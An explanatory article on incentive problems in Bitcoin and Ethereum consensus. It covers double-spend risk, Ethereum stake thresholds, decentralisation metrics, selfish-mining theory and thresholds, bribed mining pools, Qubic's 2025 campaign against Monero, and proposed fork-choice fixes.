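# Misaligned incentives in proof-of-work and proof-of-stake blockchains

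## How blockchains pay strangers to agree

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together, with no bank or registrar holding a master copy. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry invalidates every later block. Anyone may add blocks to an open blockchain. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest systems, pay people in the system's own coins to do this. Bitcoin uses proof of work, under which miners use computing power to compete for the right to add a block. Ethereum switched in September 2022 to proof of stake, under which validators lock up coins to propose blocks and vote on them. Incentives are misaligned when a miner or validator can earn more by doing something that makes the ledger less reliable or leaves fewer people in control of it.

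### Votes that nobody can print

Digital money needs a common record because a coin is only data. Alice can sign the same coin over to both Bob and Carol, and both signatures will be genuine. If both accept, she has spent the coin twice. A central mint can prevent this by checking every payment, but then the currency depends on the company that runs the mint. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008), the pseudonymous paper that introduced the system, proposed doing without a mint. Bob can then be sure that Alice hasn't already spent the coin only if he knows of all payments, so everyone must announce payments publicly and agree on their order.

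Blockchains tie votes on the order of transactions to something scarce. Otherwise, one person could gain extra votes by opening thousands of accounts or controlling thousands of internet addresses, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A miner with 5% of the world's guessing power has a 5% chance of adding the next block, whether she uses one name or a thousand. The same is true of a validator with 5% of the locked coins.

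Proof of work and proof of stake give each competing chain of blocks a weight, according to *Part 2* of Ben Edgington's online book on Ethereum (eth2book.info). The weight is the work done on the chain under proof of work, or the value of the coins supporting it under proof of stake. A separate set of rules then uses the weights to choose between the chains.

### One block under proof of work

Suppose Alice pays Bob in bitcoin. Her wallet software signs the payment and sends it to a few nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger, and they relay it to the rest. Miners gather waiting payments into candidate blocks. Each candidate's header contains a digest of its transactions, the fingerprint of the previous block, and the nonce, an arbitrary number that the miner can change.

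The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Nodes accept a block only if its hash begins with enough zeros (strictly, if it is below a target number). The only known way to find such a hash is to keep changing the nonce and hashing again. Each extra zero bit required doubles the expected number of guesses, while checking a finished block takes a single hash. Bitcoin's difficulty, which measures how hard the puzzle is, stood at 145.09 trillion after 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). One unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2³² guesses, so a block then took about 6 × 10²³ guesses on average.

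The miner who finds a passing hash broadcasts the block. Other nodes check that its transactions are valid and spend no coin twice, and other miners accept it by starting work on a successor that contains its hash. The block's first transaction pays its miner in new coins, at present 3.125 bitcoins, and the miner also collects the fees that senders attach. In the two weeks before the November reset, fees equaled only 0.61% of the value of the new coins. If other miners build on a different block instead, the block becomes an orphan block and its miner earns nothing to cover the cost of the electricity, which is the only penalty in the system.

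Blocks should arrive every ten minutes on average, however many machines are guessing. After every 2,016 blocks, which ought to take two weeks, each node therefore recalculates the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

The 7.61% rise in difficulty on 27 November means that the preceding blocks had come about every 9 minutes 18 seconds. A miner whose machines had not changed could then expect 7.08% less income, since the old difficulty of 134.82 trillion was 0.929 times the new one of 145.09 trillion. Difficulty also falls when miners switch off their machines. It peaked at 155.97 trillion in October 2025, dropped to 124.93 trillion by mid-June 2026 and recovered to 148.36 trillion in October (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak*, 2026). Because of this adjustment, the network issues roughly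 the same number of coins per day at any hashrate (the number of guesses per second), so miners compete for shares of a fixed sum. A miner can raise her share by finding more blocks or by making other miners' blocks count for less.

Sometimes two miners find blocks at nearly the same moment, and the ledger forks. Each miner works on the version that reached her first. When the next block extends one branch, everyone moves to that branch because it is longer. Length here means accumulated work, since otherwise an attacker could build the longest branch out of many easy blocks.

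The same rule makes a double-spend possible. Alice pays Bob for a car, waits until the payment appears in a block and drives off. Meanwhile, she secretly mines a branch in which the same coins go back to her. If her branch overtakes the public one and she releases it, every node adopts it and Bob loses the payment. Replacing recent blocks in this way is called a reorganisation. Alice cannot use it to create coins or to take coins that were never hers, because nodes reject blocks containing invalid transactions.

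Nakamoto worked out Bob's risk by treating the race as a gambler's ruin problem. Let q be the attacker's share of the hashrate and p = 1 − q the share of everyone else. An attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up with probability (q/p)^z if q is less than p, and with certainty otherwise. With 10% of the hashrate and a deficit of six blocks, that is (1/9)⁶, or about two in a million. But Bob cannot see how far the secret branch advanced while he waited for his z blocks. Nakamoto assumed that the attacker's progress follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = zq/p and averaged over all the possibilities:

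P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) of [λ^k e^(−λ) / k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)]

For the 10% attacker and six blocks, this gives a risk of 0.024%, which is more than a hundred times the naive figure but still small. The required wait grows quickly with the attacker's share of the hashrate. To push the risk below 0.1%, Bob must wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10%, 24 blocks against one with 30%, and 340 blocks, or about 57 hours, against one with 45%. No wait is long enough against an attacker with half or more. A Bitcoin payment therefore never becomes strictly final, only less and less likely to be undone.

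### One block under proof of stake

The owner of an Ethereum validator locks up at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's coin), runs three pieces of software and joins a queue for activation, according to ethereum.org's guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*. Validators also queue to leave, and at most 256 ETH of stake can exit every 6.4 minutes, according to the validator-tracking site beaconcha.in. At that rate, a third of all staked ether would take more than seven months to exit.

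Ethereum schedules blocks by the clock, so it needs no puzzle or difficulty adjustment. It divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch. For each slot, the protocol randomly selects one validator to propose a block, with probability proportional to stake. The randomness comes from RANDAO, a procedure that mixes contributions from successive proposers. With about 39 million ETH staked, a validator with 32 ETH can expect to propose a block about once every 170 days.

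If Alice now pays Bob in ether, her payment waits in a public list until a proposer includes it in a block. The protocol destroys part of her fee, called the base fee, and the proposer keeps the rest, called the tip. The proposer broadcasts the block, and a committee of currently about 30,000 validators, drawn for that slot, checks it and votes. Every active validator votes once per epoch and earns new ether for voting correctly and on time. When two branches compete, nodes follow the one backed by the most stake, counting only each validator's latest vote. This rule, called LMD-GHOST, serves the same purpose as Bitcoin's longest-chain rule.

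Ethereum, unlike Bitcoin, has a point after which history is supposed to be permanent. The first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. When validators holding two thirds of the stake vote to link one checkpoint to the next, the later one becomes "justified". Once validators justify another checkpoint directly on top of it, the earlier one becomes "finalised". Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, puts the minimum wait at two epochs, or 768 seconds, and the average for a transaction at 960 seconds. Until they are finalised, the newest 63 to 95 blocks can still be reorganised.

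These rules were still in force at the end of November 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, had an activation date on a test network but none on the main network.

The two-thirds requirement makes finalised history expensive to contradict. If validators finalise two conflicting histories, each must have received votes from two thirds of the stake. Since 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds the whole by 1/3, at least a third of the stake must have voted for both, as ethereum.org's *Gasper* explains. Validators sign their votes, so the double vote is provable, and the protocol can destroy the offenders' coins (slashing). Edgington put a third of the stake at almost 13 million ETH in 2026.

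An attacker's power rises in steps. The thresholds below come from *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, also on ethereum.org.

| Share of stake | What its holders can do | What stands against them |
|---|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop finality by going offline or refusing to vote with the rest | A drain on their stake until the others again hold two thirds |
| 34%, with control over message timing | Finalise two conflicting histories | Loss of their entire stake, after which users must pick one history |
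| More than half | Decide which branch wins, exclude transactions, make short reorganisations | Users agreeing among themselves to follow a different branch |
| Two thirds | Finalise any history they like and replace finalised blocks | The same appeal to users |

In the 34% case, the attacker shows one block to half of the honest validators and a rival block to the other half, then votes for both. Each branch receives 34% plus half of the remaining 66%, or 67%. This attack is hard to carry out on a real network because it requires precise control over which messages reach whom. Going offline takes no skill, and the protocol counters it with the inactivity leak. The leak begins after more than four epochs without finality and slowly drains the stake of validators who are not voting with the majority.

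*Combining GHOST and Casper* (Buterin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) proved safety and two forms of liveness for an idealised version of this protocol, under stated assumptions. In practice, the interaction between the protocol's two halves, fork choice and finality, has been what Edgington calls "a rich source of issues" and has needed repeated fixes.

### When following the rules pays best

Nothing described so far forces a miner to be honest. A miner can leave out Alice's payment, build on an old block or keep a new one secret, and no node can tell whether the miner did it on purpose. Nakamoto relied on self-interest instead. A greedy attacker with more computing power than everyone else combined would have to choose between stealing back payments and mining new coins, and "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules". Honest mining would earn the attacker more new coins than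 all other miners combined, while fraud would reduce the value of the coins the attacker already holds.

Nakamoto offered this as a conjecture, writing that the incentive "may help" keep nodes honest. The argument covers only a majority miner with two options, and leaves open whether a smaller miner could profit by breaking the rules in a cleverer way. It also assumes that the attacker's wealth is tied to the coin, which may not be true of someone who rents machines for a day or has bet on the price falling.

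Nakamoto wanted the protocol to be what economists call incentive-compatible, meaning that no participant can expect a higher profit by breaking the rules while everyone else follows them. If u(s) is a participant's expected profit from strategy s when everyone else obeys the rules, then u(obey) ≥ u(s) must hold for every participant and every available s. Game theorists call universal obedience under this condition a Nash equilibrium.

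The condition covers only one participant deviating alone, so a protocol can satisfy it and still reward a group that deviates together. It also allows ties, and when breaking the rules pays exactly as well as following them, only habit and goodwill keep people following them. Whether a protocol meets the condition also depends on which profits are included in u. Edgington's *The Incentive Layer*, on eth2book.info, describes an Ethereum validator who accepted a slashing penalty of 1 ETH to gain about $20 million from the way transactions were arranged in a block. That choice was rational if u includes this outside income, but not if u includes only the protocol's own rewards and penalties.

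Bitcoin has rewards but no explicit penalties. Edgington considers this one of the few attractions of proof of work because it keeps the economics easy to reason about. Ethereum rewards useful votes, imposes small penalties for missing or late ones, and confiscates stake for acts that look like attacks. This gives its designers more ways to discourage bad behaviour, but also more rewards and penalties that they could set at the wrong level.

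### What can go wrong

Users want three kinds of security from a blockchain, and incentives may protect some but not others. They want payments to stay settled, which computer scientists call safety, and the ledger to keep running, which is called liveness. They also want open access, meaning that anyone who pays the going fee can get a valid transaction recorded, regardless of who they are or what the people adding blocks think of them.

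An attack can break one of these without breaking the others. A miner with most of Bitcoin's hashrate could refuse every payment from a particular company while blocks kept arriving every ten minutes and no one else's payments were reversed. If a third of Ethereum's stake went offline, the chain would keep adding blocks and no one's payments would be blocked, but new payments would not become final until the leak had shrunk the offline stake enough for the remaining validators to finalize blocks. A double-spend takes money from one merchant without stopping the ledger.

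Open access is the hardest of these to guarantee. Two conflicting signed votes prove an offence, but a missing transaction is only weak evidence of censorship, since it may have carried too low a fee or arrived late. ethereum.org's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls censorship resistance "currently hard to prove". The usual protection depends on having many independent people adding blocks, so that a transaction refused by one will soon reach another who wants the fee.

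### Measuring decentralisation

The number of independent parties behind a blockchain depends on what is counted. Thousands of people may own mining machines, but a few firms may have made them all, and a hidden fault in one firm's machines would affect everyone who bought them. The owners may let a mining pool, a service that combines miners' work and shares out the rewards, choose the transactions. Unconnected validators may run the same software, in which case a single bug could lead most of them to finalise an invalid chain. One company may operate validators for thousands of coin owners, or one owner may spread coins over thousands of validators. Control of a chain can be widely spread at one of these levels and concentrated at another, and an attacker or a government would usually target the most concentrated level.

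In *SoK*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) review how researchers measure blockchain decentralization. They distinguish block production, coin ownership, the communication network and governance, and know of no method that combines them into one score. Most published work covers block production or coin ownership, where two measures are common.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of entities that together control enough power to break the system. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the entities' shares, from largest to smallest, the coefficient is the smallest k for which s₁ + … + s_k exceeds the threshold. The threshold is one half for proof of work. For Ethereum, a threshold of one third is also useful, since that share can halt finality. The Herfindahl index, borrowed from competition policy, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It ranges from near 0 for many tiny participants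 to 10,000 for a monopoly.

On a hypothetical chain, six operators produce 28, 20, 16, 14, 12 and 10 per cent of the blocks. The two largest produce 48 per cent together and the three largest 64 per cent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3 at the one-half threshold and 2 at one third. The Herfindahl index is 784 + 400 + 256 + 196 + 144 + 100 = 1,880. Under the bands that Ovezik and colleagues quote from US antitrust practice, this market is moderately concentrated, because high concentration begins at 2,500. In 2023 US agencies lowered that cutoff to 1,800, which would make the same market highly concentrated. Both cutoffs mark the point where regulators begin to worry about prices, and neither was designed for blockchains.

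Suppose that the operators with 16% and 14% belong to the same company. The largest share becomes 30%, which together with the 28% share makes a majority. The coefficient falls from 3 to 2 and the index rises to 2,328, even though each operator produces the same share of blocks as before. More than half of the studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed made no attempt to group accounts under their real owners, so they probably made their chains look more decentralised than they were.

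Chance distorts the figures too. Nobody can observe a miner's hashrate directly, so researchers infer it from the blocks she finds. Bitcoin miners produce about 144 blocks a day, so for a pool with 10% of the hashrate, a share measured over one day is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Over a week the error is typically about one point, which is why Ovezik and colleagues used seven-day windows.

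The number of participants is even less informative. If a hundred hobbyists joined the six operators and together produced 1% of the blocks, the number of participants would rise from 6 to 106, but the Nakamoto coefficient would stay at 3 and the Herfindahl index would fall only to about 1,843. The review found a similar split in data from real proof-of-work chains, where the number of participants and the evenness of their shares varied separately. On proof-of-stake chains, the two moved together.

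## Withholding blocks to earn more than a fair share

Nakamoto's argument for honest mining covered only a miner with most of the hashrate. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a miner with much less can profit by breaking the rules. The strategy, called selfish mining, is to keep new blocks secret and release them when this will orphan other miners' blocks. The attacker loses some blocks too, but the others lose proportionally more. Since miners compete for a fixed sum, a larger share of the surviving blocks eventually means a larger income.

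### The strategy, state by state

Suppose one attacker has a share α of the hashrate and everyone else follows the rules. The attacker's moves depend only on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is longer than the public one.

- Lead of zero: everyone works on a single public chain. If another miner finds the next block, the attacker accepts it. If the attacker finds it, the attacker keeps it secret and has a lead of one.
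- Lead of one: if the attacker finds another block, the lead grows to two. If another miner finds one, the attacker publishes the secret block at once, and the network faces a tie between two branches.
- Tie: the attacker works on its own branch. Other miners work on whichever block reached them first, which puts a fraction γ of them on the attacker's side. With probability α the attacker finds the next block and earns both rewards on its branch. With probability γ(1 − α) another miner extends the attacker's block, and each side earns one reward. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α) another miner extends the rival block, and the attacker earns nothing.
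- Lead of two: if another miner finds a block, the attacker publishes both secret blocks. Its branch is now longer by one, so everyone moves to it and the other miner's block becomes an orphan.
- Lead of three or more: each time another miner finds a block, the attacker publishes one secret block and its lead falls by one.

The value of γ depends on which block reaches miners first. An attacker with many well-placed nodes can hear of a rival block early and get its own block to most miners first, which brings γ close to 1. If the rival block always arrives first, γ is 0.

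To find the attacker's income, Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the system visits each state. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the long-run frequencies of leads of zero, one and two, and p₀′ for the frequency of ties. Then p₁ = αp₀, p₀′ = (1 − α)p₁ and p₂ = p₁ × α/(1 − α). Each further step up multiplies the frequency by α/(1 − α) again, so a small miner rarely builds a long lead. Weighting the rewards in each state by these frequencies gives the attacker's long-run share of the accepted chain:

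R(α, γ) = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

An attacker with 40% of the hashrate can gain from withholding blocks even if no other miners build on its block in a tie (γ = 0). Out of 1,000 blocks, the attacker finds 400 and the others find 600. The attacker loses 59 blocks in failed races and the others lose 236, which leaves 341 for the attacker and 364 for everyone else. The attacker therefore has 48.4% of the accepted chain. The same strategy hurts a smaller miner. At γ = 0, an attacker with 28.33% of the hashrate gets only 24.56% of the blocks.

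| Attacker's hashrate | Share of blocks at γ = 0 | At γ = 1/2 | At γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Setting R equal to α gives the share of hashrate above which the strategy is profitable, (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). The threshold is one third at γ = 0, one quarter at γ = 1/2 and zero at γ = 1. An attacker with more than a third of the hashrate therefore profits even if it loses every tie in which another miner finds the next block. In 2013, Eyal and Sirer wrote that a group of any size could carry out the attack. The 2018 journal version of *Majority Is Not Enough* says only that this "may be feasible" unless one makes certain assumptions, which in practice are about γ.

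Above the threshold, the attacker's income grows faster than its size. At γ = 0, an attacker with 35% of the mining power earns 36.7% of the blocks, and one with 45% earns 65.2%. Eyal and Sirer argued that rational miners would therefore join the attacker's pool until it held a majority and could ignore everyone else's blocks.

### Why the profit arrives late

Selfish mining cannot be profitable until the difficulty adjusts. An honest miner normally gets every block she finds into the chain, and withholding blocks cannot increase that number. In the example above, the 40% attacker loses 59 of its 400 blocks and gains nothing in return before the adjustment. The other miners also earn less.

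The gain comes from the difficulty adjustment. Orphan blocks don't count towards the 2,016 blocks that trigger it, so with 29.5% of blocks orphaned, the period lasts almost 20 days instead of 14. The attacker gets only 975 blocks in that time, while honest mining would have earned it about 1,144. The shortfall of 169 blocks is worth about 530 bitcoins at the current reward. The protocol then cuts the difficulty by almost 30%, and accepted blocks again arrive every ten minutes. The attacker now earns 975 blocks every two weeks instead of the 806 it would get from honest mining. It breaks even after about 34 days if nobody else's hashrate changes.

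By the same arithmetic, a 35% attacker loses six times as much in its first period as it gains in each later one, so it takes far longer to break even, about 103 days.

Researchers have tried to avoid this delay, for example by mining selfishly for one difficulty period and honestly for the next, which collects the benefit of the lower difficulty without wasting any blocks. Doger and Ulukus (2025) review this work in *Incentive Attacks in BTC* and find that such an attacker is ahead at the end of every second period but falls back into loss in between. In their own comparison, alternating has negligible short-term benefits and is less efficient in the long run than the original strategy.

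### The search for the true threshold

Eyal and Sirer's formula gives the share of hashrate above which one particular strategy earns more than honest mining. Honest mining may not be the most profitable choice below that threshold, because a better strategy might work with less hashrate. For instance, their attacker abandons its private chain as soon as it falls a block behind, but it might earn more by continuing to mine on that chain.

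*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) models an attacker who chooses a move in every possible position, and gives an algorithm that finds a strategy as close to the best one as desired. The algorithm also gives an upper limit on what any strategy in the model could earn, and therefore a minimum hashrate for a profitable attack.

All such strategies are limited because each of the attacker's blocks can displace at most one honest block, even at γ = 1. Out of 1,000 blocks mined, an attacker with 40% of the mining power could at best keep all 400 of its own and displace 400 of the other 600, leaving it with two thirds of the chain. In general, the attacker's maximum share is α/(1 − α), which Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol*, use as their benchmark for the most that selfish mining can earn on Bitcoin.

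In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias and colleagues (2016) tried to settle the threshold by mathematical proof instead of computation. In their model, honest mining is every miner's best choice if no miner has more than 30.8% of the hashrate, and it stops being so somewhere below 45.5%. The upper bound is well above the one third at which Eyal and Sirer's attacker already profits, which is possible because the model gives miners fewer moves. The model also assumes that all honest miners take the honest side in a tie.

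*Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, 2026) removes both restrictions. Miners in its model can withhold any blocks, release some of them, return to older blocks, stop mining for a while, or mine honestly with part of their machines and strategically with the rest. The model also replaces γ with two numbers, one for when the public chain catches up with the attacker's secret branch, as in Eyal and Sirer's ties, and one for when the attacker catches up with the public chain after falling behind.

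To prove that honest mining is best for a miner with share p, Sakurai and colleagues assign a score to every position in the race. For every possible move, the expected value of the reward, minus p times the growth of the chain, plus the next position's score, must not exceed the current score. If such scores exist, no strategy can earn more than p in the long run. The lower bound is the largest p for which a computer search finds them. For the upper bound, they test a family of specific attacks, including Eyal and Sirer's, and take the smallest share at which any attack is profitable.

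They ran both procedures in exact arithmetic for a million combinations of the two tie-breaking numbers, and the bounds never differed by more than 0.00000024. They also proved that the threshold never rises as ties become more favourable to the attacker, which confines the threshold for combinations in between to an interval less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. This nearly settles the theoretical question for a network where published blocks reach everyone immediately.

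Blocks take seconds to spread, which causes accidental forks. Sakurai and colleagues allow for these by discarding a fraction s of honest blocks, which changes a hashrate threshold α* into (1 − s)α*/(1 − sα*). Eyal and Sirer put accidental forks at about one per 60 blocks in 2013. If every such fork made an honest miner lose a block, a threshold of 33.3% would fall only to 33.0%. But Sapirshtein and colleagues modelled delays directly and found that there is no threshold, so even small miners have a reason to break the rules occasionally. This incentive is much weaker than one to run a sustained campaign, but it means that limiting miners' hashrate cannot make Bitcoin strictly incentive-compatible.

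### Pools that take small bribes

All of these thresholds assume that everyone except the attacker follows the rules. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel, 2025) replaces the honest miners with pools that publish their blocks promptly but, in a fork, work on whichever branch pays them most. An attacker can attract these pools by leaving a payment on its branch for whoever extends it, for example by omitting high-fee transactions from its blocks so that the next miner can collect their fees.

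In a tie, every such pool then mines on the attacker's branch except the one that found the rival block, which wants to save its own reward. In the earlier hypothetical chain, the operators have 28%, 20%, 16%, 14%, 12% and 10% of the hashrate. If the 28% pool attacks, the pool that keeps working on the rival branch has on average (0.20² + 0.16² + 0.14² + 0.12² + 0.10²)/0.72, or about 15%, of the hashrate. The attacker's branch therefore gets the next block about 85% of the time, compared with 28% if no other pool helped.

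Let β be that average of 15%, and ε the bribe needed to make a pool switch, as a fraction of the block reward. Sarenche and colleagues proved that a simple version of selfish mining beats honest mining if

β < [α − ε(1 − α)²] / [(1 − α)(1 − ε)]

The attack pays for the 28% pool as long as the other pools would switch for less than about 42% of a block reward, whereas the same pool would lose money using Eyal and Sirer's strategy at γ = 0. If pools switch for any bribe, the attack always pays for the largest pool, whatever its size. It also does more damage when the remaining hashrate is spread evenly, because no single victim can then resist much. Breaking up the second-largest pool would therefore make the largest one more dangerous.

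Sarenche and colleagues applied the condition to the blocks that Bitcoin pools found between December 2022 and August 2024. The largest pool would have profited in every month, even if the others had demanded 30% of a block reward to switch. These results depend on the pools' sizes and on an assumption about how the pools would behave. Pools that expect to be in business for years might refuse a bribe that helps a rival reduce their income.

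The same paper describes an attack that requires no secret blocks. When a smaller pool finds a block, the attacker offers a bribe to anyone who produces a competing one. One of the two blocks must become an orphan, and after the difficulty adjusts, each orphaned block is worth α of a block reward to the attacker. The bribe has to cover the risk that the victim will defend its block, so it costs roughly the victim's share of the hashrate plus 2ε. When ε is close to zero, any pool can therefore profit from attacking any smaller one. This attack, too, loses money until the first difficulty adjustment.

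### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, the blockchain network Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency that uses proof of work. Qubic directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, and it presented its mining on Monero as a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed what happened in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*.

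Lee and Kim first had to work out which blocks were Qubic's. Monero sends each mining reward to a fresh one-time address, so a block doesn't reveal its miner. They ran their own Monero node from 29 September to 17 October and collected earlier blocks from public nodes. From 26 September they also queried Qubic's mining pool every five seconds to see which block it was telling its miners to extend. Two members of the Monero community, Sergei Chernykh and DataHoarder, supplied a separate list of blocks gathered by watching Qubic's network traffic.

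Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field of the reward transaction that miners can fill as they like. Lee and Kim used this pattern to label 13,000 blocks as Qubic's, and 12,989 of them also appeared in the community's list. The list contained 782 more that the pattern had missed, including 93 orphans that had never reached the public nodes. After each weekly round, Qubic published its view keys, which allow outsiders to recognise payments to an address and so provided a further check. The final data covered 58,944 blocks, of which Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 to Qubic.

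That is 23.38% of all blocks, including orphans. Qubic came close to or exceeded half in a few individual hours, but it never reached 51% over a whole day or week. An attacker needs a lasting majority to control the ledger, so the takeover claim was false in the sense that matters for security.

The campaign did disrupt Monero. In quiet times, abandoned branches were almost always one block long. When Qubic was most active, both Qubic and other miners had more blocks orphaned, and more of the abandoned branches were several blocks long. A recipient who accepted a payment after one or two blocks therefore faced a greater risk that a reorganisation would remove it.

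Lee and Kim identified ten periods, totaling about 430 hours, in which a steady stream of orphans suggested that Qubic was withholding blocks. Its estimated hashrate averaged 28.33% in these periods, and γ was close to zero because its blocks tended to reach other nodes late. The formula predicts that such an attacker will get 24.56% of the accepted blocks. Qubic got 25.75%, more than predicted but less than it would have earned by mining honestly.

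Qubic did not follow Eyal and Sirer's strategy consistently. In the longest period it often published its blocks while it still had a comfortable lead, which avoids ties but wastes less of other miners' work. In at least eleven cases it mistakenly mined two blocks on the same parent, so they competed with each other. Its estimated share of the hashrate exceeded one third in five of the ten periods, but its share of accepted blocks exceeded its share of the hashrate in only two of those five. In one of the other three, it had 38% of the hashrate but only 28% of the accepted blocks.

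Monero gives a selfish miner a better chance than Bitcoin does to recover early losses, because it adjusts its difficulty continuously from recent blocks. Lee and Kim therefore included the gaps after each period of withholding, when Qubic could mine at a reduced difficulty. They calculated what the difficulty would have been without the withholding and found that the reduction had earned Qubic the equivalent of 462 extra blocks, or 6.3%, in the gaps. Over the periods and gaps together, Qubic received 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it would have received by mining honestly at the same hashrate. Lee and Kim also tried 80 variations of the criteria for choosing the periods, and in all of them Qubic earned less than its hashrate warranted during the withholding itself.

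Qubic also had income from outside Monero. It reported that it sold the coins it mined, used the proceeds to buy back and destroy some of its own QUBIC tokens, and paid bonuses to its miners. Miners' potential gains therefore depended partly on QUBIC, and publicity for Qubic might have been worth more than the lost blocks. An attacker may also want to harm the target coin. Market prices don't clearly show that either goal was met. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by 1.0% and QUBIC's by 43.2%, though many other things could have moved both.

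Monero's supporters responded to Qubic's attack by intercepting the messages it had to send its miners with details of the block they were working on. They could sometimes use these messages to reconstruct a secret block and publish it before Qubic intended. Qubic then encrypted the messages, changed its keys repeatedly and finally left some transactions out of the block templates it shared, which made it impossible to reconstruct blocks in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the community's efforts had reduced Qubic's earnings.

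In August 2025 Monero developers also discussed two more systematic responses. One was detective mining, in which other pools read the hash of the hidden block from the attacker's instructions to its miners and build on it themselves. This needs new pool software but no change to Monero's rules. But honest pools would be extending a block they could not fully check and helping the attacker's branch win. The other was a version of Publish or Perish, a rule that has nodes give less weight to blocks that arrive late.

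### Changing how miners choose between branches

Eyal and Sirer proposed a small change to Bitcoin in which miners who see two branches of equal length pick one at random instead of taking the one they saw first. This fixes γ at 1/2 however well connected the attacker is, which raises the threshold from as low as zero to one quarter. Miners could adopt the rule one by one, and each adoption would help.

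Random tie-breaking would also help an attacker with poor connections, because the fraction of honest miners who mine on its block in a tie (γ) would rise from 0 to 1/2. For Qubic, with 28.33% of Monero's hashrate in 2025, this would have raised the textbook attack's expected share of blocks from 24.56% to 30.0%, turning a loss into a profit.

A rule based on timing avoids this. If miners prefer the most recently created block in a tie, a block that the attacker has been hiding will usually lose to the honest block that prompted its release. Heilman proposed such a rule in 2014, but it requires timestamps that the attacker cannot forge, which Bitcoin lacks. Favouring late blocks also weakens the incentive to keep the network fast. Maeda, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin*, calculated how delays affect mining income when everyone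 is honest. Under Bitcoin's present first-seen rule, every miner with less than half the hashrate gains by sending her own blocks and receiving other people's faster. Under the latest-block rule, their formula implies that a large miner gains by receiving a smaller miner's blocks late, because any block she finds in the meantime will probably win the tie. However, of the rules they compared, the first-seen rule gives well-connected miners the largest advantage.

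*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, 2026) proposed inertial mining. Miners accept any block that extends the chain they are working on, as they do now, but switch to a branch that would replace existing blocks only if it is longer by at least *I* blocks. If *I* is 2 or more, a selfish miner who publishes two secret blocks to beat one public block would not get them to switch.

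Mueller-Frank and colleagues proved that, for a large enough I, no miner can gain from any deviation as long as every miner has less than half the hashrate. The required I grows as the largest miner's share approaches one half. If a miner has more than half, at most one miner keeps a lasting share of the blocks in any equilibrium. This guarantee is much stronger than a threshold of a quarter or a third, and it requires no change to the format of blocks or the rules for accepting them.

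The proof assumes that a published block reaches everyone at once. In an accidental fork on a real network, miners who saw different blocks first would each stay on their own branch until one was I blocks ahead, so the fork could last longer than it does now. Merchants would have to wait longer before trusting a payment, especially if I were large.

Neither approach works if miners choose the branch that pays them most, because, as Sarenche and colleagues point out, a pool that does this doesn't care whether a block arrived late. The remaining option is to remove the reward for wasting other people's work. If the protocol counted orphans when setting the difficulty, the 40% attacker in the earlier example would keep earning only 341 blocks, compared with 400 from honest mining. Someone would have to report the orphans, and blocks would arrive more slowly while the attack lasted. Doger and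 Ulukus also doubt that this would make honest mining the most profitable strategy in the long run, because honest miners who are losing money can leave, which increases the attacker's share.

Some more ambitious redesigns have made the problem worse. In several proposed systems, miners solve many smaller puzzles side by side, and a block combines L of the solutions. This steadies miners' income and makes double-spends harder. But Doger and Ulukus devised withholding attacks on three such designs and found all three easier to exploit than Bitcoin in many realistic settings. In Tailstorm, withholding is profitable for any miner with more than 1/L of the hashrate, which is 2% when L is 50, and in Bobtail it is profitable for miners of any size.

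### Why Bitcoin has seen so little of it

Mueller-Frank and colleagues write that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years. They cite statistical evidence from Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024) that is consistent with selfish mining on other proof-of-work chains. The evidence is strongest for Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash, both far smaller than Bitcoin.

A long, profitable withholding campaign on Bitcoin would probably have been noticed. At γ = 0, even an attacker just above the one-third threshold would orphan almost a quarter of all blocks, and blocks would arrive about every 13 minutes until the difficulty fell. A well-connected attacker could profit at a smaller size and leave fewer traces. Brief or occasional withholding would be even harder to tell from ordinary network delay, so it could have happened undetected.

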